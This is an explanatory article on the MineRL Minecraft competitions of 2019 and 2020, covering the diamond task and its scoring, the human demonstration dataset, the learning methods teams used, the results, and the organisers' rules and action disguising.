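# The MineRL competitions: learning Minecraft tasks from human demonstrations and human feedback

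## The diamond task, the human recordings and the ways of learning from them

MineRL was a series of five competitions in which teams trained computer programs to play Minecraft, a video game whose players gather materials in a world of blocks and turn them into tools and buildings. They ran between 2019 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. The three Diamond competitions (2019, 2020 and 2021) set a single task, obtaining a diamond, and supplied recordings of people playing the game. The two BASALT competitions (2021 and 2022) set tasks with no score, so people had to judge the results.

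The organisers were originally concerned about how much practice reinforcement learning requires. A program that learns this way tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward when something goes well, and gradually becomes more likely to choose the actions that led to reward. Between 2016 and 2019 the method produced famous players of Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, but only after more practice than any person could get through. The proposal for the first contest, *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), collected the figures. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself, AlphaStar went through 200 years of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five needed more than 11,000 years of Dota 2. Even the simple Atari games of the 1980s took between 44 million and over 200 million frames. Fewer and fewer research groups had the means to reproduce such results, and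 nobody can collect that much experience outside a simulator, for instance with a self-driving car.

Recordings of people playing are a possible solution, since one group can collect them once and everybody else can use them. The Diamond competitions therefore handed out recordings and, in their restricted form, capped simulator experience at eight million frames. That is roughly 110 hours of play, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020), or about 444 full-length episodes. For comparison, the best Atari results of the time used 20 billion frames, according to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020). The recordings came to over 60 million frames and did not count against the cap, so a method could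 be "sample-efficient" in the competitions' sense while using several times more human play than play of its own.

### The task and its scoring

ObtainDiamond puts the agent (the program that plays) at a random place in a newly generated world, with no items. Twenty times a second, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of what a player would see and a list of what it is carrying, then chooses an action. Each such exchange is called an environment frame, or step. An episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond, dies, or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of game time (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*).

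According to *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020), each action combines thirteen discrete choices (such as whether to walk forward, jump or attack, which item to craft and which block to place) with two continuous ones that turn the camera. Crafting is easier for the agent than for a human player, who has to arrange materials in a menu with the mouse. The agent crafts with a single action once it has the materials.

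Diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores, and only an iron pickaxe can mine them. Making the pickaxe requires a long chain of other items. Experienced players complete the chain in 5 to 15 minutes, but an agent that acts at random has practically no chance of completing it. The organisers therefore rewarded agents for each item along the way, once per episode.

| Item | What the player needs first | Reward | Running total |
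|---|---|---|---|
| Log | A tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | Logs | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | Planks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | Planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks, sticks, a crafting table in place | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | Wooden pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | Stone, crafting table | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | Stone, sticks, crafting table | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | Iron ore, furnace, fuel | 128 | 291 |
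| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingots, sticks, crafting table | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |

Milani and colleagues describe the reward as doubling with each item and quadrupling at the diamond. This is nearly right, but two items share the reward of 4 and two share the reward of 32.

The running totals show how far an episode with a given score got. One worth 11 points reached the crafting table, one worth 99 reached the stone pickaxe, and one worth 547 lacked only the diamond. Scheller and colleagues report that the human demonstrations average 1,004 points, with a maximum of 1,571. Since an episode without a diamond can earn at most 547 points, this average implies that between 45 and 64 per cent of the recorded episodes ended with one.

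An average score is harder to interpret than the score of a single episode. The competitions ranked agents by the milestone score, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, averaged over the evaluation episodes (100 in 2019 and 2021). An agent that makes a crafting table in every episode but never gets further scores 11, and ranks below an agent that obtains a diamond in one episode of 100 and nothing in the rest, which scores 15.7. The best score that Kanervisto and colleagues report for 2021, from the division without restrictions on method, was 645.55. This is above the 547 points for getting as far as an iron pickaxe, but the agent found diamonds in only 21 of its 100 episodes. Those 21 episodes supplied about half of the total, and the other 79 averaged roughly 400 points.

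### The recordings

The demonstrations came from MineRL-v0, a dataset that Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) collected on a public Minecraft server and described in *MineRL*. Players found the server on ordinary server lists, consented on a web page to anonymous recording, and installed a plugin. They then chose a task and earned in-game currency in proportion to the reward they obtained.

The plugin recorded the packets of data that passed between the player's copy of the game and the server, rather than video of the screen. The researchers later replayed each session by sending its packets to a fresh copy of the game. This allowed them to render the same session at another resolution or with different textures and lighting, and to label it automatically, for example with the moment at which each item appeared in the inventory. Every twentieth of a second yields one state-action pair,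 which combines the image and the state of the game with the player's key presses and mouse movements. The release holds over 60 million such pairs from 1,002 player sessions. The researchers give the total as "500+ hours", which must be a cautious figure, since 60 million pairs at twenty a second come to more than 830 hours.

Besides ObtainDiamond, the recordings cover five set tasks. In Treechop, the player starts in a forest with an iron axe and collects up to 64 logs. In Navigate, the player follows a compass to a spot about 64 metres away and then searches for the exact goal by eye. In the other three, the player has to obtain an iron pickaxe, cooked meat or a bed. The recordings also include Survival, the ordinary open-ended game, in which players set their own goals. Much of this material is indirectly relevant to ObtainDiamond, because getting an iron pickaxe involves every step of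 getting a diamond except the last. Most of the recordings show play at expert speed, which Guss and colleagues define as the average time of players with at least five years' experience.

### Learning from reward alone

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, and Q-learning does this by way of a table or network of values. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. For the best possible policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

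Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Learning consists of nudging the left side towards the right side after every experience.

An agent standing at a crafting table with planks and sticks gets 8 points as soon as it crafts a wooden pickaxe. If the first stone is then 100 steps away and γ is 0.99, the 16 points for stone add 16 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 5.9, to the value of crafting the pickaxe. That brings the value to about 13.9, before counting any later rewards. The same arithmetic shows why ObtainDiamond is so hard. A diamond 1,000 steps ahead, which is fifty seconds of play, adds only 0.04 points to the value of the current action. The agent can learn the pickaxe's value only after it has made one at least once and seen what follows, because its estimates cannot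 include a reward it has never received.

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the values. The agent keeps its past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It computes the right side of the equation with a second "target" network, an older copy of the first, so that the target does not shift with every update. A DQN also needs a finite list of actions, since it has to compare their values. Minecraft allows thousands of combinations of buttons and camera movements, so anybody who wanted to use Q-learning there had to shorten the list first.

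### Copying the players

Behavioural cloning does not use reward. It trains a network by supervised learning to give a high probability to the action a that the player took when presented with the recorded image and inventory, s. It usually minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the recordings, where π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to the player's action.

Kanervisto and colleagues, who entered such a clone in the 2019 competition, had a problem specific to crafting. A player makes one crafting table in a game but attacks, walks and turns thousands of times, so individual crafting actions make up around 0.01 per cent of the data. Their agents reliably gathered wood and made a crafting table, but seldom placed it, even when they needed it to make the next item. When the researchers hard-coded the crafting actions, the scores of three agents rose by 30, 37 and 92 per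 cent. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because crafting a wooden pickaxe is about as rare in the recordings, and the agents gave it a probability above one half when it was possible.

A more general difficulty is that the clone's own actions determine what it sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account. A clone that errs with probability ε per step in situations like the recorded ones may stray into a situation that its training doesn't cover, where it makes further mistakes. In the worst case it never recovers, and a mistake at step t spoils all T − t remaining steps. Summing ε(T − t) over the episode gives about εT²/2, and the paper cites a bound of this kind, in which the extra loss can grow as T²ε, with the square of the task's length. In ObtainDiamond, T is 18,000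 steps, or fifteen minutes. A clone that errs once in a thousand steps will make its first mistake, on average, after fifty seconds. If that mistake is to walk into a pit that competent players never had to climb out of, it loses the remaining fourteen minutes.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the clone play, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the clone reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This works well when a single error is easy to recover from, like a wrong turn in a forest, but less well when it isn't, like a step into lava. The competitors couldn't use DAgger because they had no expert to question and the rules forbade extra data.

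Later theory weakened the case against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with the logarithmic loss given above, the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided the total reward is bounded and the network can represent the expert's policy. The second condition is doubtful in Minecraft, because a human player remembers the cave mouth passed a minute ago, while the network of Kanervisto and colleagues received one frame at a time. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this kind of mismatch between expert and learner, rather than a shortage of data, may be the more fundamental reason a clone's errors grow with the length of the task. There were therefore still good reasons to expect cloning alone to struggle in a fifteen-minute task, though they differ somewhat from those given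 in 2019.

### Combining the two

The dataset came with a small trial in which Guss and colleagues tested these methods on Treechop and two versions of Navigate. The sparse version gave a single reward of 100 at the goal, and the dense version added a reward for every metre gained. The researchers reduced the available actions to ten. Each reinforcement learner had about 12 million frames, 50% more than the later competitions would allow. The scores are averages over each learner's best 100 consecutive episodes, so they all overstate typical performance.

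| Method | Treechop | Navigate, sparse | Navigate, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.81 | 1.00 | −4.37 |
| A2C (adjusts the policy directly, without demonstrations) | 2.61 | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| DQN | 3.73 | 0.00 | 55.59 |
| DQN with pre-training on demonstrations | 4.16 | 6.00 | 94.96 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.23 | 5.57 |
| Median human | 64 | 100 | 164 |

Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning did no better than chance at cutting down trees, the first step towards a diamond. Guss and his co-authors conclude that methods with access to human data did better in all the tasks. This is true of the best such method on each task, but not of all of them. On the dense version of Navigate, the clone scored a tenth of what plain DQN did. The clone was also inconsistent at Treechop, where its standard deviation was 31 points. Demonstrations evidently helped, but which way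 of using them helped depended on the task.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with running Q-learning only on recordings that probably explains the weak result of the pre-trained DQN on Treechop. The players took one action in each situation, so the recordings don't show what the other actions are worth. The network's estimates for those actions are arbitrary, and some are too high. The maximum in the Bellman equation selects these overestimates, and the updates pass them on to earlier states. The pre-training on Treechop consisted of such updates. Nobody checked whether this problem occurred there, but the weak result is consistent with it.

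Their own algorithm, DQfD, became a standard starting point for MineRL teams. It trains the network on a sum of four losses,

J = J₁ + λ₁Jₙ + λ₂Jₑ + λ₃Jᵣ,

in which the λs set the weights. J₁ is the ordinary Q-learning loss, the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Jₙ is the same for n steps at a time (ten in their experiments): it adds up the rewards actually received over ten steps before it resorts to an estimate, so that the points for a log reach the approach to the tree sooner. Jᵣ penalises large weights and keeps the network from memorising a small set of demonstrations. The remaining term deals with the untried actions:

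Jₑ = max [ Q(s, a) + l(aₑ, a) ] − Q(s, aₑ).

Here aₑ is the action the player took, the maximum runs over all actions a, and l is a margin, 0 for the player's action and 0.8 for any other. The loss is zero only when the value of the player's action is at least 0.8 above that of every alternative. For example, if the player held down the attack button in front of a tree, then jumping, turning away and crafting must all have values at least 0.8 lower, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value will attack. An agent trained on Jₑ alone would imitate the player, but its values would not predict reward. The two Q-learning terms link the values of successive states, which lets the agent keep learning by trial and error.

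DQfD first trains the network only on demonstrations. The agent then begins to play and trains on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations, which stay in the replay buffer permanently. The margin loss still applies to the demonstrations but not to the agent's own actions, since there is no reason to copy those.

DQfD was tested on 42 Atari games, with three to twelve recorded human games for each. Over the first million steps, it did better than a strong DQN variant in 41 of them. The variant needed 83 million steps on average to catch up, about ten times as many as a MineRL team was allowed. DQfD also surpassed the best human demonstration in 14 games, whereas pure imitation stayed below the demonstrator's level in every game. In tests on two of the games, removing either the margin loss or the ten-step loss made the agent worse. These results are encouraging for a competition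 that limits frames, although Atari has only 18 actions and no chain of tools comparable to Minecraft's.

Another approach is to clone the players first and then improve the clone by reinforcement learning. Scheller and colleagues tried this on ObtainDiamond. Their clones averaged between 10 and 16 points, depending on how the network took in the inventory. After eight million frames of plain reinforcement learning, the average had fallen to 2.9. The agents had become better at getting the early items but no longer got the later ones. A clone reaches wood in many episodes and iron ore in very few, so nearly all of the updates concern wood, and they overwrite what the network had learned from the recordings about iron. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is particularly damaging here because the reward for iron ore is 64 times the reward for a log.

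### Dividing the task

A hierarchical policy divides the task among several low-level policies, and a controller above them decides which one acts. Each low-level policy is usually formalized as an "option", which consists of the situations in which it may start, the rule by which it acts, and a condition for stopping. An option for stone could start once the agent holds a wooden pickaxe, dig, and stop when stone appears in the inventory. It can earn a reward for the stone within seconds or minutes, without waiting for the agent to obtain a diamond. Its mistakes also have less time to accumulate.

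The recordings can also be used to divide the task into subgoals, without a programmer specifying them. In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) end one subgoal and begin another whenever a new item appears in a player's inventory. They count which item follows which across all the recordings to build a graph of subgoals, then convert the graph into an order for completing them. They train a separate Q-network for each subgoal with the DQfD losses, on the stretch of play that belongs to it. Converting the graph involves rules of thumb, and they acknowledge that it comes with no guarantee that learning will converge.

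Because each subgoal has its own network, each network would otherwise train on only part of the human data. Skrynnik and his co-authors therefore also train every network on the recordings from the other subgoals, but without the margin loss or the subgoal's reward. The network that digs for stone is then not trained to imitate a player chopping wood, but it can still learn from those recordings how to get around an obstacle or float up out of deep water.

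## The 2019 competition: a hierarchical learner comes within one item of the diamond

More than 1,000 people registered for the first competition. According to Milani and colleagues, who organised it, participants made 662 submissions, and none of their agents obtained a diamond. A team from Moscow called CDS won with a hierarchical policy. In rare cases, its agent got as far as an iron pickaxe, the last item a player needs before mining a diamond. It averaged 61.61 points, compared with 1,004 for the human players.

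### The rules

Most of the rules were meant to stop teams from winning by using more computing power than others or by writing their own knowledge of Minecraft into their programs.

The cap of eight million frames limited how much a learner could practice. The rules also restricted computing power to a fixed time on a single machine with one graphics processor, so that a small research group could compete with a large company. Milani and colleagues give the time limit as six days, but it is four days in the original proposal and in the papers of two of the finalists.

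In Round 1, teams submitted a trained agent with its code, and the organisers' server scored the agent. The ten best teams went on to Round 2, where they submitted only code and the organisers trained each agent themselves, starting from random weights. Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*, give three reasons for this: researchers often report the random seed on which their method did best, undocumented changes can make a result impossible to reproduce, and an organiser who runs the training knows how many frames it used. Retraining is expensive, so only ten teams reached this stage, with up to five attempts each. The proposal by Guss and colleagues had planned for twenty teams with two attempts each. Luck still played a part, since each team's best training run counted.

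A team could have got around the retraining by hiding a trained network's weights among its code. The organisers therefore deleted all files over 4 MB, a size that can hold about a million weights at the usual precision. In Round 2 they also used textures that no team had seen, so a network trained in advance on ordinary Minecraft would have received images of trees and stone unlike those in its training data. They re-rendered the demonstrations with these textures and changed the actions as well.

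The last important rule barred teams from using a manually specified policy as a component of their agent, including a handwritten rule for when a hierarchical agent switches between its low-level policies. Any player can list the items in order from log to diamond. An agent that followed such a list might do well, but its success would reveal little about learning.

### The results

| Team | Final score | Method |
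|---|---|---|
| CDS | 61.61 | A separate Q-network for each item, trained on demonstrations; practice in the game for logs |
| mc_rl | 42.41 | Imitation only, with no play in the simulator |
| i4DS | 40.80 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| CraftRL | 23.81 | Ready-made crafting and digging routines with a learned controller |
| UEFDRL | 17.90 | One network trained by behavioural cloning |

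Milani and colleagues compared the methods of the top nine teams. Six used some kind of hierarchy, and seven used the human data (karolisram and Elytra did not). All nine shortened the list of actions, so none of them tried to learn Minecraft's controls as the organisers had supplied them.

It isn't entirely clear how many of the methods were hierarchical. The organisers describe mc_rl's entry as hierarchical imitation, yet the team's later paper on an improved version describes a single network for the whole task. The top-scoring agent was hierarchical, but it also differed from the others in several other ways.

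### How the winning agent learned

*Hierarchical Deep Q-Network from Imperfect Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2019) describes CDS's agent, which chose among only ten actions and repeated each choice for four frames. All ten combined attacking with a small turn of the camera, a step or a jump. To use the recordings, the team had to translate what the players did into these actions, taking the first one on the list that matched. If a player turned right by ten degrees, looked up by five and ran forward, the training data showed a five-degree turn to the right with an attack. The translation made the recordings usable for Q-learning but introduced many small errors.

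The team next extracted a chain of subtasks from the order in which items appeared in the players' inventories, and combined repeated items into a quantity. One such chain begins with six logs, 24 planks, a crafting table, four sticks and a wooden pickaxe. The quantities matter because one log yields only enough planks for a crafting table, with none left for a pickaxe. The agent had to complete each subtask before starting the next.

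Two components worked on each subtask at the same time. A Q-network took the screen image as input and controlled movement and digging. The other component issued the crafting actions that appeared in the recordings at that point in the chain. Because CDS's Q-networks never had to learn when to craft, CDS avoided the problem that limited UEFDRL's clone, which seldom placed its crafting table.

CDS trained these networks with the DQfD losses, but it did not use the demonstrations permanently as DQfD does. It kept them in one buffer and the agent's own experience in another, and drew each training batch from both. The share of demonstrations fell steadily as training went on. In a follow-up paper, Skrynnik and colleagues write the rule as

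share of own experience in episode k = min(1, k/d),

where d is the episode at which the agent stops using demonstrations. If d is 50, a batch of 32 examples contains only demonstrations at the start, 16 demonstrations after 25 episodes, and none from episode 50 onwards. They call this forgetting. It is deliberate, unlike the catastrophic forgetting that ruined the clone of Scheller and colleagues.

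The reason is that translation distorts some recorded actions, and the margin loss still treats them as the best ones. While this loss applies, the agent cannot fully act on its own evidence that another action works better. CDS found that its agent stopped improving at a certain level while the demonstrations remained. Removing them too early also did harm, because the agent lost their guidance before it could play.

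The follow-up paper tests this explanation in several games. In Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, agents given good demonstrations improved markedly only after they stopped using them, but agents that dropped them immediately after pre-training did badly. On Treechop, the agent with forgetting scored 62 and ordinary DQfD scored 49. The team also mapped which parts of the image most affected each agent's choices. For the DQfD agent, these included blocks irrelevant to chopping trees, while for the agent with forgetting, they were mostly the crowns of distant trees and the trunks of near ones.

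A further experiment on Treechop makes the benefit of forgetting look smaller. Forgetting clearly helped with a crude list of seven actions, but with a better list of ten it did about as well as keeping demonstrations at a fixed 10 per cent of every batch. CDS had used ten actions in the competition. It may be enough to remove most of the demonstrations, and it is unclear how much the gradual schedule added to the winning score.

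CDS's three submissions to the final round give a better idea of where the points came from.

| Submission | Pre-training steps per network | Practice in the game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | None | 20.72 |
| 2 | 10,000 | Log network only | 55.08 |
| 3 | 50,000 | Log network only | 61.61 |

Only the network that gathered logs practised in the game, while the others learned entirely from the recordings. It played 200 episodes of Treechop and then 300 of a version of ObtainDiamond that rewards every item collected rather than only the first of each kind. Reinforcement learning improved only this one skill, but the total score almost tripled because an agent that fails to find wood cannot do anything else. These are single submissions, but a difference of 34 points between the first two is hard to attribute to chance.

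### How close it came

Skrynnik and colleagues later retrained the winning method and tested it on 1,000 episodes. They could not recreate the competition's limits, so this version had no cap on training time or frames. It still scored about the same as the original. They compared it with two versions of their follow-up method, one with an automatically extracted chain of subtasks and one with a chain they had modified using rules of thumb.

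| Episodes out of 1,000 that reached the item | Winning method | Follow-up, automatic chain | Follow-up, modified chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 859 | 882 | 867 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 713 | 744 | 789 |
| Stone pickaxe | 642 | 698 | 751 |
| Iron ore | 96 | 109 | 231 |
| Furnace | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron ingot | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average score | 57.7 | 74.1 | 104.3 |

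"Within one item of the diamond" therefore describes roughly one episode in 80. More than half of the winning agent's episodes got no further than a stone pickaxe. Finding iron was the main obstacle. Of the 642 agents that had the tool for it, 96 succeeded. The team's claim in its first paper that the agent plays "at the human level" is untenable, because the agent scored about 6 per cent of the human average. The single diamond in the last column was an advance, but it came after the competition, without the competition's limits and with a chain that people had adjusted.

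The furnace figures show a weakness of a fixed chain. A player can make a furnace from stone alone and earn 32 points for it, but in all three columns the number of furnaces equals the number of iron ingots, which suggests that the agents made one only after they had found ore to smelt. If the winning agent had made a furnace in each of the 642 episodes in which it had a stone pickaxe, its average would have risen by about 20 points without bringing it any closer to a diamond. Two milestone scores can therefore differ partly because of the order in which agents collect items, rather than how far they get.

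The same counts give a rough estimate of the noise in the final ranking. If each later item implies the earlier ones in the chain, the scores of individual episodes have a standard deviation of about 68 points. The competition averaged scores over 100 episodes, so the standard error would be nearly 7 points. CDS's 19-point lead over mc_rl is probably real. The 1.6-point gap that put mc_rl in second place, ahead of i4DS, is very little evidence that mc_rl was better.

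### Imitation without practice

The team mc_rl, from the University of Freiburg and Intel Labs, came second without using any of its eight million frames, and received a research prize for the most surprising result. Its score was twice that of CDS's first submission, which had also learned from recordings alone.

*Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger version of mc_rl's method, behavioural cloning, and reports separate tests of its parts. The team kept 112 combinations of movements and camera turns, many more than CDS. It trained only on recordings in which the player reached the goal within the time limit, and removed all frames in which the player did nothing. To reduce noise, the team repeated each training run three times, saved eight snapshots of the network per run, and averaged the scores of the best snapshots.

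The size of the network made a large difference. The small network from the original DQN work scored 27.9, a network with six residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) scored 39.2, and one with eight scored 49.7. Doubling the width of the largest network raised the score only to 53.4, a gain within the variation between runs. Flipping images from left to right, along with the corresponding actions, helped almost as much as using a better network. Without it, the network with eight blocks scored 28.8. Changing sharpness, contrast and brightness did not reliably improve the score.

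Adding recordings of Treechop also helped considerably. Those recordings contain no inventory, so the team added inventories picked at random from early in the other recordings. Even with 60 million frames, the dataset had too few examples of finding and chopping trees.

Two of the comparisons are directly relevant to CDS's method. Ordinary cloning did better than DQfD's margin loss, and adding the Q-learning loss to the margin loss made the agent worse. Skrynnik and colleagues had used both losses for pre-training, which may partly explain why their first submission scored so low. But cloning did better only when the agent sampled its actions from the predicted probabilities. When it always took the most probable action, it did worse than the agent trained with the margin loss. The paper doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that an agent stuck against an obstacle will repeat the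 same useless action if it always takes the most probable one, whereas random sampling will eventually free it.

The best version made a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of its episodes and an iron pickaxe in about 1 per cent. Its average score was 74.5, well above CDS's winning score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the later tests used different textures (the organisers had not released those of the final round) and the team chose its best snapshots by letting them play. Running eight snapshots for 100 episodes each can take up to 14.4 million frames, more than the competition allowed in total.

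This choice was hard to make without running the agent in the game, even though a clone can be trained without playing. In ordinary supervised learning, researchers stop training when the error on unseen data begins to rise. Here, the error on unseen recordings rose during training while the agent's score kept improving, and snapshots with nearly identical errors played very differently.

UEFDRL, from the University of Eastern Finland, chose cloning partly because it expected steadier results than from reinforcement learning. Kanervisto and colleagues report that this expectation was wrong. In one training run, stopping at the right moment raised the average score from 9.5 to 13.1. The order of the data was one source of instability, because the software supplied with the recordings read consecutive frames from each game, which made neighbouring batches similar. Drawing batches from a buffer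 of 500,000 mixed examples cut the variation in training error to a quarter. It did not raise the competition score, which was 21.7 in Round 1 without the buffer and 17.9 in Round 2 with it.

UEFDRL also had trouble with image changes. A run in which the team varied brightness, contrast and noise, but left everything recognisable to a person, scored 6.0. Much weaker changes, barely visible, produced better agents. Together with mc_rl's results, this suggests that small choices in training can matter as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

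The gap between one clone's score of 42 and another's 18 is harder to explain. UEFDRL predicted each part of an action independently, while mc_rl predicted whole combinations of movements. UEFDRL also removed sideways and backward steps and did not train on Treechop. Neither team tested the other's choices in its own system, so any of these differences could be responsible.

### Practice without losing the demonstrations

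i4DS, a Swiss team, used all eight million frames to improve a clone. Its members, Scheller and colleagues, used four additions to prevent catastrophic forgetting and measured their effect step by step. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clone before practice | 16.2 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 2.9 |
| With experience replay | 9.6 |
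| With replay and separate networks | 15.7 |
| With replay, separate networks and advantage clipping | 27.1 |
| With replay, separate networks and CLEAR | 37.5 |
| With all four | 39.9 |

i4DS's method uses an actor, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which predicts the total reward the agent can still expect. The two are separate networks so that training one doesn't disturb the other. Experience replay worked best when each batch contained fifteen old examples for every new one. The clone had never learned to predict rewards, so i4DS trained only the critic for the first 500,000 frames.

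These two measures merely brought the agent back to where the clone had started. The improvement came from the other two. Advantage clipping changes how the agent responds to disappointment. The advantage of an action is

A = r + γv′ − V(s),

where r is the reward received, v′ the estimated value of the next situation, and V(s) the critic's prediction beforehand. Ordinary training makes an action more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. i4DS replaced every negative value with zero. If the critic expects 30 points and the agent gets 5 because it has fallen into a cave, the agent no longer unlearns the sensible digging that came before. A clone's results vary so much that the critic is often wrong, and this makes such false alarms common.

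CLEAR, an existing method for learning several tasks in succession, penalises the agent for moving far from its earlier behaviour. It compares the agent's current action probabilities and the critic's current predictions with those stored in the replay buffer. An agent that has seen iron ore only once can then keep most of what it knew about iron while it practises on trees. The difference between CLEAR alone and all four measures is smaller than the variation between training runs, so clipping may add little to CLEAR.

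The best single episode earned 163 points, the total for every item up to and including iron ore, for both the clone and the trained agent. Eight million frames of practice made the agent reach the later items more often, but it never obtained an item that the clone had not. The trained agent also did no better than mc_rl's clone, which had no practice. Practice helped a weak clone, but in 2019 a team could gain about as much by building a stronger one.

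### The hand-coding rule

The organisers could count frames and hours because they ran the training. The ban on hand-written strategy was harder to enforce, because somebody had to read the finalists' code and distinguish reasonable simplifications of the game from strategy.

CraftRL's agent shows how fine that distinction was. According to CraftRL's *MineRL Competition 2019*, the team first trained an agent to chop trees by reinforcement learning. Breaking a log takes more than 65 consecutive frames of attacking, which an agent that picks a new action every frame will almost never manage by chance. CraftRL therefore made "attack" a single choice that lasts 35 frames, so two in a row last 70. The team also found that fixing the camera's vertical angle helped the agent collect more logs.

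The team then wrote four further options by hand: digging down, and making a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The wooden pickaxe option was a complete script that made sticks and a crafting table, put the table down, made the pickaxe, then broke the table and picked it up. A controller chose among the options based on the inventory. The team trained this controller on converted demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, which complied with the ban on hand-coded switching. But the programmers had supplied most of the knowledge, and because none of their options smelted iron, the agent could not have earned more than 163 points.

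CraftRL reports average scores of 50 and 70 in its own training and validation environments, compared with 23.81 in the final. Unfamiliar textures could explain the drop, although UEFDRL scored higher on the organisers' servers than on its own machines and could not identify why.

CDS's agent is a less obvious case. It followed a fixed order of subtasks, much like the list that the rule forbade programmers to write, but CDS had extracted the order from recordings. Its list of ten actions also reflected a good deal of knowledge about the game, since constant attacking suits chopping and digging but not most other tasks. UEFDRL disabled the action for putting down a tool so that its agent could not lose its pickaxe. All of the top nine teams made such choices when they shortened the list of actions. For the 2020 competition, the organisers encoded actions and inventory as meaningless numbers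 so that programmers could no longer tell which action made a pickaxe.

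## The 2020 competition: disguised actions, lower scores and a disqualified winner

The second competition kept the task, the recordings and the cap of eight million frames, but the organisers hid the meaning of the actions and the inventory from the teams. No agent obtained a diamond, and most scores were far lower than in 2019. The team cit-ec.de originally came first with 72.51 points, but the organisers later disqualified it. That leaves HelloWorld, a team from Huawei, Tianjin University and Tsinghua University, as the winner with 39.55 points.

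### Why the organisers disguised the game

In 2019, a team could write its own list of actions as long as the list did not depend on the state of the game. This rule allowed CraftRL's script for making a wooden pickaxe. Milani and colleagues report that a committee spent more hours than expected checking code for hand-written strategy. According to Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge—back for a second year—benefits organizers*, the hierarchical methods in the 2019 entries prompted the organizers to disguise the actions in 2020.

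*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, the proposal for the new contest by Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021), first tightened the written rules. Teams could no longer specify any action by hand, such as "walk forward for 2 seconds" or "break a log and then place a crafting table". They also could not reward an agent for approaching things that look like trees, although they could reward it for reaching unfamiliar situations, since that requires no knowledge of Minecraft. The disguise was meant to make these rules hard to break.

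The organisers disguised the actions and the inventory by training an autoencoder for each. In an autoencoder, one neural network (the encoder) turns an input into a list of numbers, in this case 64, and another (the decoder) turns the list back into the input. An agent had to output 64 numbers, which the decoder converted into movements, camera turns and crafting. It also received its inventory as 64 numbers, with no entry labelled "logs" or "planks".

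Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, give the loss that the training minimised. In slightly simplified notation, it is

L = E over x of [ d(f(g(x)), x) + H(g(x), Z) ] + E over z of [ H(f(z), X) ],

where E stands for an average, X is the set of valid actions (or inventories), and Z is the set of lists whose numbers all lie between −1 and 1. The x are random samples from the game's own actions or inventories, and the z are random lists from Z.

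The first term, d, measures how far the decoded action is from the original. It is the squared difference for continuous quantities such as camera angles, and the cross-entropy for discrete choices such as which item to craft. If the encoder gave two actions the same list, the decoder could recover only one of them, and an agent could never choose the other. Training continued until the error was at most 10⁻¹², so in practice every action remained available.

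The two H terms are hinge losses, which are zero inside the permitted set and grow in proportion to the distance outside it. For Z, the hinge loss adds up the amounts by which the numbers exceed 1 or fall below −1. The list (0.4, −1.3, 0.9) has a loss of 0.3, all from the second number. The first hinge term keeps the encoded actions within a known range. The second makes the decoder return a valid action for any list in that range, even one that was never recorded. Without it, a learner that tried random lists could produce actions that the game does not allow.

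The organisers changed both the encoding and the textures for the final round. A team that had worked out which list made a pickaxe could not just copy it into its code, because that list would mean something else when the organisers retrained the agent. The program had to find the useful actions again from the newly encoded recordings. The *NeurIPS 2020* rules page on AIcrowd, the site that ran the contest, also prohibited any attempt to bypass the encoding.

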